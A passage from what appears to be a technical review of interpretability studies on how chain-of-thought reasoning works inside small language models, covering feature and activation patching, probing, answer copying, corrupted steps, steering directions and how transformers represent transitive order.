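The results do not contradict each other. CoT increased activity only in later layers and on closed tasks, and Chen and colleagues examined neither. Chen and colleagues also measured the effect of the prompt before the model replied. Yang and colleagues measured activity during the reply, which reflects both the prompt and the text the model has already written. To find out whether the studies agree, a researcher would have to apply both definitions to the same model, layers and tokens.

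### How well the features can be explained

Chen and colleagues also asked whether CoT leads to features that are easier to interpret. GPT-3.5 wrote a short description of each sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature from the texts that activated it most, then used the description to predict where else the feature would be active. The explanation score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, so a perfect description would score 1.

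| Model | Direct | CoT | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.016 | 0.018 | 0.935 |
| Pythia-2.8B | −0.013 | 0.056 | 0.004 |

These are averages over 50 features per prompt. The difference in the larger model is unlikely to be due to chance, but both of its scores are very low. A correlation of 0.056 means a description accounts for about 0.3% of the variation in a feature's activity. Some CoT features scored around 0.6, so a few may have a clear meaning, but most descriptions were nearly useless under either prompt.

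### Copying features between prompts

The patching experiment is the only part of either study that tests for a causal effect. Chen and colleagues copied SAE features from one prompt's last token to the other's on up to 1,000 problems. The table shows approximately how much the correct answer's log-probability changed when they copied the features that differed most. The figures come from the appendix to an earlier version of the paper.

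| Model | SAE features per hidden-state entry | CoT features into direct run | Direct features into CoT run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 4 | Falls to −8 | Also falls, less steeply |
| Pythia-70M | 8 | Always negative, lowest −3 | +3 with two features, +1 with 128 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 4 | +2.5 with two features, later +1.8 | Little change |
| Pythia-2.8B | 8 | +3.2 with two features, later +2.4 | Gradual rise |

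Patching CoT features into the direct run made the correct answer more likely in the larger model and less likely on average in the smaller one. In the smaller model, the effect also varied widely between problems, with the answer's log-probability rising or falling by as much as 30. A change of 30 multiplies or divides the probability by about ten trillion, which suggests that patching often severely disrupted the small model.

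Chen and colleagues conclude that CoT features in the larger model have a causal role in reasoning, but random features often worked better. They infer that the useful information is spread over many moderately active features. The abstract's figures, an improvement "from 1.2 to 4.3", appear in the paper alongside the comparison with random features. They must be gains in log-probability, since a log-probability itself can't be above zero.

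That inference is doubtful, because the paper describes the random features as a sample from the whole SAE. If 200 of the 10,240 features in the smaller SAE for Pythia-2.8B were active for a given problem, a random set of 20 would include 0.4 active features on average, and most patches would change nothing. A large gain would then need another source, which could be the SAE's error in reconstructing the hidden state. Passing the state through the SAE without replacing any features would show how much of the gain comes from this error, but the paper reports no such control.

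Using a separate SAE for each prompt is another problem, because the two SAEs' features don't match. If the copied values came from the other prompt's SAE, random features might do as well as selected ones because both were arbitrary.

The last tokens of the prompts also differ. The CoT prompt ends with "A:", while the direct prompt, as described, contains only the question. The copied features may therefore encode that an answer comes next, which would make wrong numbers more likely too. Comparing how much the copied features raise the probability of the correct number and of plausible wrong numbers would test this.

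### What a higher log-probability means in a weak model

A gain of 3.2 in log-probability multiplies the probability of the correct answer by about 25. A model that starts at 0.01% rises to 0.25% and still almost never answers correctly, while for one that starts at 3%, the correct answer becomes the most likely one. The gain alone is therefore weak evidence that a model can solve more problems, and Chen and colleagues do not report accuracy on GSM8K for either model.

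Chen first planned to score patches by how close the model's number came to the correct one, but switched to log-probability because a closer number doesn't imply better reasoning. A higher log-probability for the correct number doesn't imply better reasoning either. Log-probability is still useful for detecting effects too small to change the answer, especially in weak models, but showing that patching helps a model solve problems requires having the model generate answers, as Mehrafarin and Konstas did.

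### Two sizes and a claim about scale

The earlier version of the paper describes the contrast between the two Pythia models as "a clear scale threshold". The abstract of the published version calls it a contrast "for these two scales", which fits the evidence better because testing only two sizes can't distinguish a sudden threshold from a gradual change.

The comparison also varies the relative depth of the patch along with model size. Pythia-70M has 6 layers and Pythia-2.8B has 32, so layer 2 is a third of the way through the first and a sixteenth of the way through the second. After a patch at that layer, the smaller model has four layers left to use the new information or recover from a disruption, while the larger has thirty. A fairer comparison would patch both models at the same relative depth.

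The evidence that model size changes CoT's effect on explanation scores is weaker than the two p-values suggest. CoT raised the average score by 0.069 in the larger model and by 0.002 in the smaller one. Given the variation among features, the two effects differ by only about two standard errors, which is close to the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Comparisons of sparsity across model sizes also have to account for differences that occur without CoT. Szatkowski and colleagues found that when answering directly, larger Gemma, Llama and Qwen models generally tolerate the removal of more activations. The Pythia family includes several models between 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters, so researchers could repeat the sparsity and patching experiments at each size to see where, if anywhere, the effect of CoT changes abruptly.

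## How written reasoning steps carry information to the answer

Once a model has written a reasoning step, every later token can attend to that step's hidden states, so the step may supply a result that the answer needs. But the model could also have reached the answer while reading the question, in which case the answer would not depend on the steps. Researchers have tried to distinguish these cases by tracking when the answer appears in the hidden states, by altering the written steps, and by moving activations from chain-of-thought (CoT) replies into direct ones.

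### When the answer becomes readable

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, used arithmetic problems in which they could follow every value. In one, A = 1 + B and B = 2 + 3, and the model has to find A. Three worked examples in the prompt led the models to write their steps in a fixed order. The models repeat both equations, state that B = 5, repeat the equation for A, substitute 5 for B to get A = 1 + 5, and end with A = 6.

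A separate linear probe, trained for each variable at every token and layer, predicted the variable's value, which was always a single digit. No sum appeared in both the training and the test problems, so a probe could not succeed by memorising sums such as 2 + 3 = 5. The table gives the best probe's percentage accuracy before and during the chain for the four models with up to 8 billion parameters.

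| Model | B, before | B, during | A, before | A, during |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 33.2 | 95.4 | 17.8 | 93.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.5 | 100 | 17.9 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 56.1 | 100 | 18.6 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.6 | 100 | 26.0 | 100 |

The value of A, which takes two steps to compute, was almost unreadable before the chain. Five of the nine models in the full study had the same probe accuracy for A, 17.8%, which suggests that their probes had learned only to predict the most common digit. The value of B, which takes one step, was partly readable before the chain. During the chain, both values became readable a few tokens before the model wrote them.

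Putting the equations in an order that let the model calculate as it read made little difference. With A = 2 + 3 followed by B = 1 + A, the value of B, which takes two steps to calculate, was still readable only about 21% of the time in Qwen2.5-7B. For an equation that the answer did not need, probe accuracy never exceeded 44% in that model. Only a value that the problem stated outright, such as B = 2, was fully readable before the chain of thought.

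Qwen2.5-7B can often do both steps without writing them. When Kudo and colleagues had it write only an answer such as "A = 6", it was right 77.8% of the time, although probes could recover the value of A in only 40.8% of cases before the reply began. The model apparently does much of the calculation when it has to produce the digit, and writing the steps first delays when it must do so.

These problems all require calculation. Kudo and colleagues cite earlier work by Kyle Cox in which a probe could predict the final answer before the model began its chain of thought, on tasks such as judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible. A model can answer such questions from memory, so writing out the reasoning may add little.

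### Looking up a written result

A linear probe can miss a value that the model stores in a more complicated form, so Kudo and colleagues also used activation patching. They ran Qwen2.5-7B on two problems with different numbers and copied one equation's hidden states in four neighbouring layers from one run into the other. They counted a patch as successful if the output changed to the value from the other problem.

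Patches to the chain could change the final answer, while patches to the question had little effect. Intermediate values also depended mainly on the chain. The 5 in "B = 5" depended on "B = 2 + 3" in the chain but hardly at all on the same equation in the question. The 5 in "A = 1 + 5" depended on "B = 5" and not on "B = 2 + 3". The model therefore seems to reuse the result it has written instead of doing the sum again.

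The design favours this outcome in two ways. The chain repeats every equation from the question, so the model can take them from there instead of from the question. Kudo and colleagues also kept the rest of the chain's text fixed, so a patch to the question could not affect the answer by changing which steps the model wrote. They conclude that the chain is faithful to the answer, but they tested only how the chain affects the answer, not how the question affects the chain.

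When a model looks up results it wrote earlier, a mistake in writing one can also affect later steps. In some of Llama-3.2-3B's wrong replies, probes could decode the correct value from the model's internal representations a few tokens before it wrote a different one. In one case, the correct value of B was 4, but the model wrote 0.

### Copying the number before the answer

In Kudo and colleagues' problems, the model has to write a final value that has not yet appeared in the text. But ordinary solutions usually reach the result in the last step and then repeat it as the answer. *The Readout Shortcut* (Liu, 2026) studied that repetition in three instruction-tuned models with 1 to 2 billion parameters.

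Liu took GSM8K problems that the model could solve with CoT, put a worked solution into the model's reply, added the marker that comes before the answer, and let the model write only the answer. Liu then altered the numbers in the solution. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and the set of problems differs slightly from row to row.

| Solution in the reply | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
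|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 100 | 99.6 | 60.4 |
| Correct answer kept, other numbers wrong | 100 | 99.1 | 58.0 |
| All numbers wrong | 7.9 | 11.7 | 3.7 |
| Steps correct, answer replaced by a wrong number | 7.6 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| Steps correct, text cut before the answer appears | 39.9 | 18.3 | 5.8 |
| No solution | 10.6 | 1.9 | 1.4 |

Keeping the correct answer in an otherwise wrong solution raised accuracy by 54 to 92 points. Correcting the other numbers as well added at most 2.4 points. Gemma's figures are lower partly because it often failed in this setup even when the solution was unchanged.

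When the steps were right but the final number was wrong, Qwen and Llama gave that wrong number more than 90% of the time. Qwen did much better when the solution stopped before the answer, so it could sometimes finish the calculation but did not do so when there was already a number to copy. In 77% of the cut solutions given to Qwen, a single operation on two numbers in the last sentence gave the answer. Qwen solved 45% of these and 23% of the others, compared with 11% when it had no solution to read.

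The models copy the last number they see far more often when the wording presents it as the answer. Liu added a wrong number after the correct solution and varied the words around it. When "The answer is" introduced the number, Qwen copied it 89% of the time and Llama 88%. The rates fell to 21% and 34% with "Note:" in front of the same number, and were 45% and 26% with a bare number.

Liu concludes that the final answer is largely independent of the steps before it. This holds for the last token, but repeating a result that was just computed is also a reasonable way to end a solution. People wrote the solutions in the main experiment, so the experiment cannot show how a model arrives at the number in its own reasoning chain, and Liu makes no claim about that.

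In a further test, the models wrote their own solutions. The answer matched the last number in the chain in 96% to 97% of all replies and in 91% to 96% of those with wrong answers. Liu argues that if the models calculated their answers, the wrong ones would match other numbers in the chain more often. However, a model that made a mistake in its last step and then repeated the result would produce the same match.

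Attention heads carry out part of the copying. In Llama-3.2-1B, Liu switched off the five heads that attended most to the correct answer, and accuracy fell from 99% to 79%. Switching off five random heads had no effect. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, switching off the top five also had no effect, and accuracy dropped sharply only after about 14 heads were switched off, so the copying is spread across more heads in that model.

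Larger models copy less indiscriminately. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B still relied on the correct answer being in the text, but Qwen copied a wrong number only about 10% of the time and Llama between 5% and 32%, depending on the number. Correct steps also added 20 points to Llama's accuracy. Liu tested only these two models at that size, but the results are a reason not to apply the 54 to 92 points to models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which most activation research uses.

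Copying also explains why the order of the steps matters so little in arithmetic. Shuffling the steps of a GSM8K solution preserved most of its benefit, and nearly all of it if the step with the answer stayed last. On a BIG-Bench Hard task about the order of three objects, the answer is a letter, so there is no final number to copy, and guessing would give 33%. Shuffling the steps there lowered accuracy from 89.5% to 39.5% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 43.1% to 9.2% for Llama-3.2-1B. The tasks also differ in other ways, so the lack of a number to copy may not be the only cause.

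### Wrong steps in easy and hard tasks

If a wrong number appears right before the answer, the model has no chance to correct it. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) gave models that chance by altering one step in a chain that had led to a correct answer, deleting everything after it and letting the model continue. The alteration could be a wrong number, a swapped operator or a misleading statement, such as a confident claim that another option is correct.

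The experiments used Gemma-2-9B (slightly above this report's size limit), Llama-3.1-8B, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Each table cell gives the model's normal accuracy, followed by the percentage of altered reasoning chains that ended in a wrong answer. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
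|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 86.5 / 3.9 | 74.8 / 22.3 | 57.9 / 40.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3 / 12.4 | 40.8 / 62.8 | 40.1 / 65.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 38.5 / 5.1 | 52.4 / 2.7 | 20.2 / 16.8 |

A wrong step harmed Gemma's and Llama's answers more on tasks where the model was less accurate to begin with. The same pattern appeared within MMLU, where the questions share one format. Gemma followed the error in 7.5% of cases in high-school psychology and 53.7% in global facts. The DeepSeek model resisted errors on all three datasets, which Jia and Mu attribute to its tendency to check its work.

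The kind of alteration also differed between datasets, with wrong numbers and operators used only on GSM8K. Jia and Mu therefore tried both kinds on GSM8K and on a harder arithmetic task from BIG-Bench Hard. The table gives Gemma's percentage of wrong answers.

| Alteration | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number or operator | 3.9 | 64.5 |
| Misleading statement | 6.5 | 18.6 |

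From a regression on all their Gemma data, Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the explained variation to difficulty and 0.8% to the kind of alteration. But in their table, changing the kind of alteration moved the error rate on multistep arithmetic by 46 points. On two other BIG-Bench Hard tasks, which involve logic and counting, wrong numbers did slightly less damage than misleading statements. Difficulty clearly matters, but so does whether the model's remaining calculation uses the altered step.

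Scoring errors also exaggerated the effect. Two people checked a sample of the continuations and found that some BIG-Bench Hard answers scored as wrong were correct. In a random part of that sample, the error rate on BIG-Bench Hard was 24% by their judgement and 44% by the original labels. By their judgement, the error rate was 15% on MMLU and zero on GSM8K, so the ranking of the datasets by error rate stayed the same.

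A model that recovers from one wrong step may still be using the chain, since it has the question and the earlier, correct steps and can write new ones. Recovery therefore doesn't show that the chain is "decorative," as Jia and Mu call it on easy tasks. Liu found that accuracy on GSM8K, the easiest dataset here for Gemma, collapsed when the solution was missing, which shows how much small models can depend on the text. Jia and Mu's models were larger and could continue reasoning, which probably explains why those models followed so few wrong numbers.

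Errors early in the chain did more harm than later ones. Across all datasets, 33.5% of alterations made a quarter of the way through led Gemma to a wrong answer, compared with 22.5% of those made three quarters of the way through. This is partly because more steps can build on an early error.

Jia and Mu also trained probes that often correctly predicted from Gemma's hidden states whether it would follow an error, but steering along the probes' directions rarely changed the outcome. Steering along a single direction had no reliable effect. Steering along eight directions at the strongest setting changed 14 of 57 replies that had followed the error.

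### Moving attention outputs into a direct run

If written reasoning builds up useful information in the activations, a researcher should be able to transfer that information to a run in which the model answers directly, without the reasoning text. In their feature patching experiments, Chen and colleagues took activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. Three later studies take them from the reasoning itself.

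Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, ran Qwen2.5-0.5B on 32 short maths problems from the SVAMP dataset. They recorded the output of every attention head at each token of the CoT reply. They then inserted these outputs, one at a time, into the direct run just after the words "The answer is".

To measure the effect, they compared the probabilities of all possible next tokens with those in the CoT run. They also calculated the margin M, the score of the correct token minus the highest score of any other, and from it the share of CoT's advantage that a patch recovered:

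recovery = (M_patched − M_direct) / (M_CoT − M_direct)

If the margin is −2 under direct prompting, 6 under CoT and 2 after the patch, recovery is 4 / 8 = 0.5.

Patching any single head had no meaningful effect. Dura and colleagues then sorted the CoT tokens by part of speech, chose the three most effective heads for each part of speech, and patched all of these heads together. This moved the direct run clearly closer to the CoT run on both measures. Patching in activations from a different problem had a weaker effect, and patching in random numbers did not reproduce the shift.

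One possible explanation for the difference between using the same problem and another one is that a CoT reply usually contains the answer near its end, so activations from the same problem may carry the answer itself. Activations from another problem cannot carry that answer, so their effect must come from something more general, such as what kind of token should follow "The answer is". Both measures cover only the first token of the answer, so we cannot tell from them how many more problems the patched model would solve.

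Dura and colleagues also switched off the chosen heads, and CoT accuracy fell from 65.6% to 0%. Switching off random heads lowered it to 37.5%. Switching off heads selected by their response to random activations lowered it to 12.5%, which is only four more correct answers out of 32 than with the chosen heads off. Switching off the chosen heads also lowered accuracy on bare sums such as 14 + 312, from 34.4% to 9.4%, so these heads were not specific to written reasoning.

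### Correct answers from failed chains

In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) moved whole hidden states from a chain of thought (CoT) into a direct prompt. For each GSM8K question, they replaced the last state of the direct prompt with the state of a single CoT token at the same layer, then let the model write up to 400 tokens. They repeated this for every token of the chain and every other layer.

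Llama 3.1 8B solved 8.7% of the questions with direct prompting and 84.6% with CoT. At least one patch led to the correct answer on 99.5% of the questions, including nearly all of those the model had failed with CoT. The figure for Qwen 2.5 7B was 99.7%.

Those percentages depend on a very large number of attempts. A chain of 170 tokens patched at 16 layers gives 2,720 attempts per question. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, at least one would succeed for 93% of questions. The share of patches that succeed is more informative. In Llama's failed chains, the median share was 8.1%, far too high to be explained by rare chance successes, and correct chains usually had a higher share.

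To test whether any disturbance would do, Mehrafarin and colleagues took about 65,000 successful patches and replaced each state with a random vector of the same length. Only 20.7% still led to the correct answer, so the content of the state matters. What that content is can be judged partly from what Llama wrote after a patch:

| Text after the patch | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Full reasoning in sentences | 62.5 |
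| Mostly equations | 51.8 |
| One shortened step | 36.6 |
| Answer only | 10.8 |

When the model wrote only an answer, it did barely better than under direct prompting. Most of the benefit came from patches that led it to write out steps again. In one example, the task is to find how long 720 grams of food will last three cats that each get 60 grams twice a day. The original chain left out the number of cats and gave six days. After a patch from the word "need" in that chain, the model wrote a new solution with all three cats and got two days.

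Differences in success rates between tokens also suggest that a patch often restarts the reasoning. In Llama, patches using states from verbs succeeded 41.8% of the time, compared with 19.2% for states from the results of calculations. Patches using states from the first quarter of the chain succeeded more often than those from the last quarter (33.6% against 22.0%). If the states mainly carried accumulated results, one would expect calculation results and later tokens to have the higher success rates.

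The state from one position and layer near the start of the chain was enough for the model to solve 80% of the questions when it had room to write, close to the accuracy of CoT. In a study by He and colleagues, raising a single feature at the first generation step had a similar effect. Some late states seem to carry the answer, since they worked best when the model could write fewer than 25 tokens. But the useful positions varied so much between questions that Mehrafarin and colleagues had to combine at least 50 of them.

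The title's claim that the solution "hides in the hidden states" is therefore stronger than needed to explain the evidence. A patch may only give the model another attempt at the question, and one of several thousand attempts can succeed where the original chain failed. Sampling the same number of ordinary CoT replies would show how often extra attempts alone produce a correct answer. Using patches from a different question's chain would show how much of the effect depends on the question.

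### Directions built from known answers

Mehrafarin and Konstas used patches of this kind to build the directions for their rotation experiment. Rotating the direct prompt's last state toward c⁺, the average of the question's CoT states whose patches gave the correct answer, had already helped. They did better with a direction that also uses c⁻, the average of the states whose patches failed:

d = c⁺ − 0.5 c⁻

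Subtracting part of c⁻ from c⁺ gives a direction, d, that points further away from the failed states than c⁺ does. For example, if c⁺ = (4, 2) and c⁻ = (4, 0), subtracting half of c⁻ gives d = (2, 2). The angle between d and c⁻ is 45 degrees, compared with about 27 degrees between c⁺ and c⁻.

Rotating toward d raised mean accuracy on Llama 3.1 8B from 46% to 85%, compared with 80% for c⁺ alone and 69% for CoT. The model generated 19 tokens per question with the rotation and 197 with CoT. The table shows percent accuracy on six of the 25 tasks and the mean across all of them.

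| Task | Llama, direct | Llama, CoT | Llama, d | Qwen, direct | Qwen, CoT | Qwen, d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 9 | 85 | 86 | 20 | 90 | 83 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 0 | 66 | 82 | 2 | 89 | 74 |
| Counting objects | 41 | 80 | 89 | 49 | 79 | 87 |
| True-or-false logic | 58 | 84 | 100 | 72 | 95 | 100 |
| Ordering three objects | 51 | 74 | 87 | 76 | 88 | 91 |
| Ordering seven objects | 30 | 42 | 70 | 50 | 52 | 78 |
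| Mean of 25 tasks | 46 | 69 | 85 | 52 | 77 | 86 |

These figures are not comparable with those of an ordinary prompting method, because building d requires the correct answer. On a true-or-false question, the successful states are those that lead the model to say the right word. Their average may point toward "True" or "False" without representing any logic, so an accuracy of 100% would not be surprising. Rotating Llama's states toward the failed average on the same task gave 7% accuracy, far below guessing, which is expected if the direction selects an option. But replies without a readable answer also counted as wrong, and they may account for some of the drop.

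Numbers are harder to build into a direction this way, and the advantage over CoT is smaller on the three tasks with numerical answers (the first three in the table). Averaged over these tasks, d beats CoT by about 9 points on Llama but trails it by about 5 on Qwen. The models also wrote out short calculations on the two arithmetic tasks, so the rotation did not replace written reasoning there.

A useful control would be to build a direction from states that lead to one particular wrong answer. If rotating states toward it produced that answer just as reliably, the directions would encode answers more than ways of solving the task.

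Mehrafarin and Konstas tested whether questions of the same kind share a direction. They averaged d over all the questions in a task and applied the average to those same questions. Mean accuracy on Llama was 46%, no better than direct prompting. But the average helped on arithmetic, raising accuracy from 9% to 32% on GSM8K and from 0% to 48% on multistep arithmetic. Perhaps the shared part of these directions makes the model write steps, which helps most when the answer needs calculation, and the rest of each direction is specific to one answer.

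Using the direction d also doesn't actually save tokens, because to build it for a new question, a researcher would need the full CoT reply, a patched run for each of its tokens (185 on average for Llama) and the correct answer. Mehrafarin and Konstas tried to predict d from the direct prompt alone, which would have removed the need for the correct answer, but accuracy stayed at the level of direct prompting.

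## Transitivity and the internal representation of order

A relation is transitive if it holds between a and c whenever it holds between a and b and between b and c. "Taller than" is transitive, but "is the mother of" and "beats" in rock, paper, scissors are not. Solving a transitive inference problem means working out the order of one pair from comparisons between other pairs, usually neighbours in the ordering. The question about Ann and Dee is an example with three given comparisons.

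There are two ways to solve such a problem. One is to chain the comparisons, going from Ann to Ben, from Ben to Cal and from Cal to Dee. The other is to give each person a position on a line, such as 4, 3, 2 and 1, and compare Ann's position with Dee's. *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (Russin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls the first strategy algebraic and the second geometric. A CoT reply looks like chaining, but the hidden states behind it could still represent each person's position on a line.

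### Distant pairs are easier on a line and harder in a chain

The symbolic distance between two items is the number of neighbouring comparisons that separate them. It is 1 for Ann and Ben and 3 for Ann and Dee. Distance should affect accuracy in opposite ways under the two strategies.

On a line, errors come from noise in the positions. If two positions differ by d, and the noise in that difference follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, then

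P(correct) = Φ(d / σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The same amount of noise is more likely to reverse Ann and Ben than Ann and Dee, so accuracy rises with distance.

In a chain, every extra link is another chance to fail. Russin and colleagues' version has a limited number of steps K, drawn at random from 1 to 5, and guesses if it runs out. Neighbours need no steps because the problem states their comparison. For other pairs, a chain that starts from Ann and takes d steps gives

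P(correct) = ½ + ½ × P(K ≥ d)

The table applies both formulas to the running example, with σ = 3 as in their illustration.

| Pair | Distance | Line | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann and Ben | 1 | 63% | 100% |
| Ann and Cal | 2 | 75% | 90% |
| Ann and Dee | 3 | 84% | 80% |

The exact figures depend on the chosen noise and step limit, but the directions do not.

Psychologists call the rise in accuracy with distance the symbolic distance effect, and they have found it in people and several animal species. Russin and colleagues produced both this effect and its reverse in the same group of 40 people. Participants learned an order of seven pictures from feedback on neighbouring pairs. When they later answered from memory, accuracy rose with distance, and typical response times stayed between 1.7 and 3.3 seconds. When they saw new pictures along with the comparisons, accuracy fell with distance,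 and response times rose from about 5 seconds for neighbours to 15 for the most distant pair. Only 22 of the 40 showed both accuracy trends, although 39 slowed down with distance on the new pictures.

A simple shortcut can produce the same pattern as the distance effect. In the question about Ann and Dee, Ann appears only as the taller person and Dee only as the shorter one, so a solver could answer correctly without linking them. Every non-neighbouring pair among the four people includes Ann or Dee, and in longer orders, distant pairs are more likely to include an end. Adding someone taller than Ann and someone shorter than Dee would remove the shortcut. Russin and colleagues did the equivalent when they tested language models on orders of 11 items and asked only about the middle seven.

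### Networks that store an order and networks that read it

Much of the detailed evidence comes from tiny transformers trained from scratch on ordering problems alone. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (Geerts, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used networks with two attention layers and no feed-forward layers. The items to be ranked were seven images of handwritten characters. Each input token held a pair of images, and the next token was +1 if the first image ranked higher and −1 if it ranked lower. Training covered only pairs of neighbours in the ranking, so questions about other pairs tested what the network had inferred.

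In one condition, the order never changed and the examples before each question were unrelated pairs with random labels, so the network had to store the order in its weights. In another, each sequence had a new order and the examples before the question compared all neighbouring items in both directions. The network then had to get the order from the context, as a language model does with Ann and Dee.

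| Training | Solves distant pairs in the middle of the order | Accuracy rises with distance |
|---|---|---|
| Order stored in weights, questions about neighbours | Yes | Yes |
| Order in context, questions about neighbours | No | No |
| Order in context, questions about all pairs | Yes | No |
| Linear regression, then order in context | Yes | Yes |

The network that stored the order in its weights represented it as something like a line. Geerts and colleagues took the last layer's activations for every pair and used principal component analysis to find the directions along which those activations varied most. The main direction accounted for about 41% of the variation. Pairs were arranged along it by distance, with neighbours in the centre and the most distant pairs at the two ends.

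The network that read the order from context and was asked only about neighbours learned to look up answers with induction heads. A first-layer head passes information about each pair to the label after it. An induction head in the second layer finds the label whose pair matches the question and copies it. This works for "Ben, Cal" but not for "Ben, Dee", which has no match in the context. The network still beat chance on pairs that included an end of the order, using the shortcut described above.

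To check that copying caused the answers, Geerts and colleagues switched off second-layer heads. One head mattered a great deal even though it did little copying. When they left on only that head and one other, accuracy depended on how strongly the other head copied.

Adding distant pairs to the training questions fixed this failure, so such networks can do transitive inference. Questions about neighbours alone contain no evidence that the relation is transitive, and a network can answer them all correctly by copying. The experiment therefore shows which solution the training tends to produce.

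More surprisingly, the network trained on linear regression solved ordering problems without further training. It had been trained to infer an unknown linear function from examples, with a new function in each sequence. Its activations arranged pairs by distance, and it had no clear induction heads.

A linear function of a pair gives each item a score and adds the scores. Because each comparison appears in both directions with opposite labels, the second item's score counts negatively. If the function must give +1 for Ann over Ben, Ben over Cal and Cal over Dee, each score must be 1 higher than the next. The result for Ann over Dee is then 3, compared with 1 for neighbouring pairs. Adding the differences therefore produces both transitivity and the distance effect.

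### How item vectors form a line

*Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (Singh, 2026) looked for the line in the embeddings, the vectors that a model retrieves for each item before the first layer. The one-layer transformers had about 50,000 parameters and learned orders of 10, 15 or 20 items from neighbouring pairs alone. With 15 items, the correlation between an item's true rank and its position along the main direction of the embeddings reached 0.96. The networks were also more confident when two items were further apart in the order, as measured by the gap between the scores of the right and wrong answers, even where accuracy was already at its maximum.

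Singh explains the line with a proof. Suppose the network reads one score per item along a fixed direction, and neighbours' scores must differ by at least γ. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours the embeddings with the smallest total squared length. These embeddings lie entirely along the fixed direction, because any other component would add length without affecting the answer. Their scores are evenly spaced and centred on zero. For four items and γ = 1, the scores are 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, and their squares sum to 5. Scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0 also have the required gaps, but their squares sum to 14.

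The proof assumes that the network compares items using a single score for each, which is much of what the proof is meant to explain. It shows why weight decay would remove everything except the score.

In the experiments, the end items were further from their neighbours than the middle items were. Singh attributes this to end items having only one neighbour, but the proof already accounts for that and still gives equal spacing. A more likely cause is that the training loss keeps falling as gaps widen. Widening a gap at the end adds less length than widening one in the middle, because it mainly moves a single item instead of pushing many outward.

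The embeddings also became less linear as training continued, and accuracy on distant pairs fell. Singh reports results from the point in training where that accuracy was highest. If weight decay favored the line, one would expect the line to persist, so the proof explains why a line is efficient but not what the network does throughout training.

### Teaching a network to chain

Russin and colleagues trained four-layer transformers to write reasoning steps before answering questions about many different orders. They then trained each network further on neighbouring pairs from one fixed order. The networks were more accurate on pairs that were further apart when they answered questions about this stored order without reasoning steps. They were less accurate on such pairs, and needed more steps for them, when the context gave a new order.

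This last result depends on what the steps contain. In the main experiment, each step repeated a comparison from the context, such as "Ben > Cal". In another version, each step stated the conclusion reached so far, such as "Ann > Cal", and networks trained that way needed slightly fewer steps for distant pairs. CoT replies often contain conclusions like "so Ann is taller than Cal", so the number of steps a model needs is not a reliable sign of whether it is chaining.

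Interventions separate the strategies better. In networks with one especially common order, Russin and colleagues found the direction in the hidden states that encoded an item's rank and removed it at every layer. Accuracy on the stored order fell sharply, while accuracy after written reasoning hardly changed. Switching off the two attention heads that attended most to the relevant comparisons instead reduced accuracy mainly after written reasoning. Recalling the stored order and reasoning in writing therefore depended on largely different parts of these networks.

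### Many short orders or a few long ones

Written steps can also hinder a model. Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, varied the shape of an ordering task to find out when reasoning helps. The task has B separate orders, called branches, each with D symbols, so B is the task's breadth and D its depth. Given two symbols, the network must determine whether the first leads to the second on the same branch. It trains on pairs up to a certain distance apart and is tested on more distant ones.

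The experiment compared two versions of a one-layer transformer with one attention head. One version answered immediately, while the other first listed the remaining symbols on the second symbol's branch. The table shows how performance changed with the task and with H, the width of the hidden states.

| | Direct answer | With written list |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on untrained distances as breadth grows | Falls in proportion to 1/B² | Stays the same |
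| Greatest depth the network can learn | Grows with H | Grows with √H |
| Greatest breadth the network can learn | Grows with H² | Grows with H² |

Doubling the length of the branches doubles the width needed by a network that answers directly and quadruples the width needed by one that writes a list. Lists therefore help most when there are many short branches, and direct answers can do better when there are a few long ones.

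Tong and colleagues explain both parts of this result. The direct network learns which symbols occurred together in training, and these associations can fail at new distances. The list reduces every question to checking whether the first symbol appears in it. But a longer list spreads the network's attention over more tokens, so the matching symbol contributes less to the answer.

The task is a weaker test of order than its name suggests. In the main experiments, every pair with the answer "no" came from two different branches, so the network could succeed by recognising whether two symbols shared a branch, without distinguishing "Ann is taller than Dee" from "Dee is taller than Ann". The list also covers the whole branch instead of only the path between the symbols. A shorter version that stopped at the first queried symbol generalised much worse. These results are better evidence about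 the drawbacks of long texts than about how networks represent order.

Tong and colleagues found a similar reversal when they fine-tuned pretrained models to judge logical statements. On the type with the longest proofs, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored up to 50 points higher when it answered directly. The Kempner Institute's *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), a summary for a wider audience, attributes the harm to long traces diluting the relevant information. Tong and colleagues are more cautious in their paper, because many of the logic failures came from proofs that the model never finished.

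### Familiar orders in pretrained models

Pretraining text contains a lot of information about sizes, dates and populations, so a pretrained language model may already represent familiar orders as positions along a line. Singh tested this in Qwen2.5-1.5B by running digits, months and size words such as "tiny" and "enormous" through the model one at a time. The correlation between rank and position along one of the main directions in the model's representations was about 0.81 for digits, lower for size words, and only 0.41 for months.

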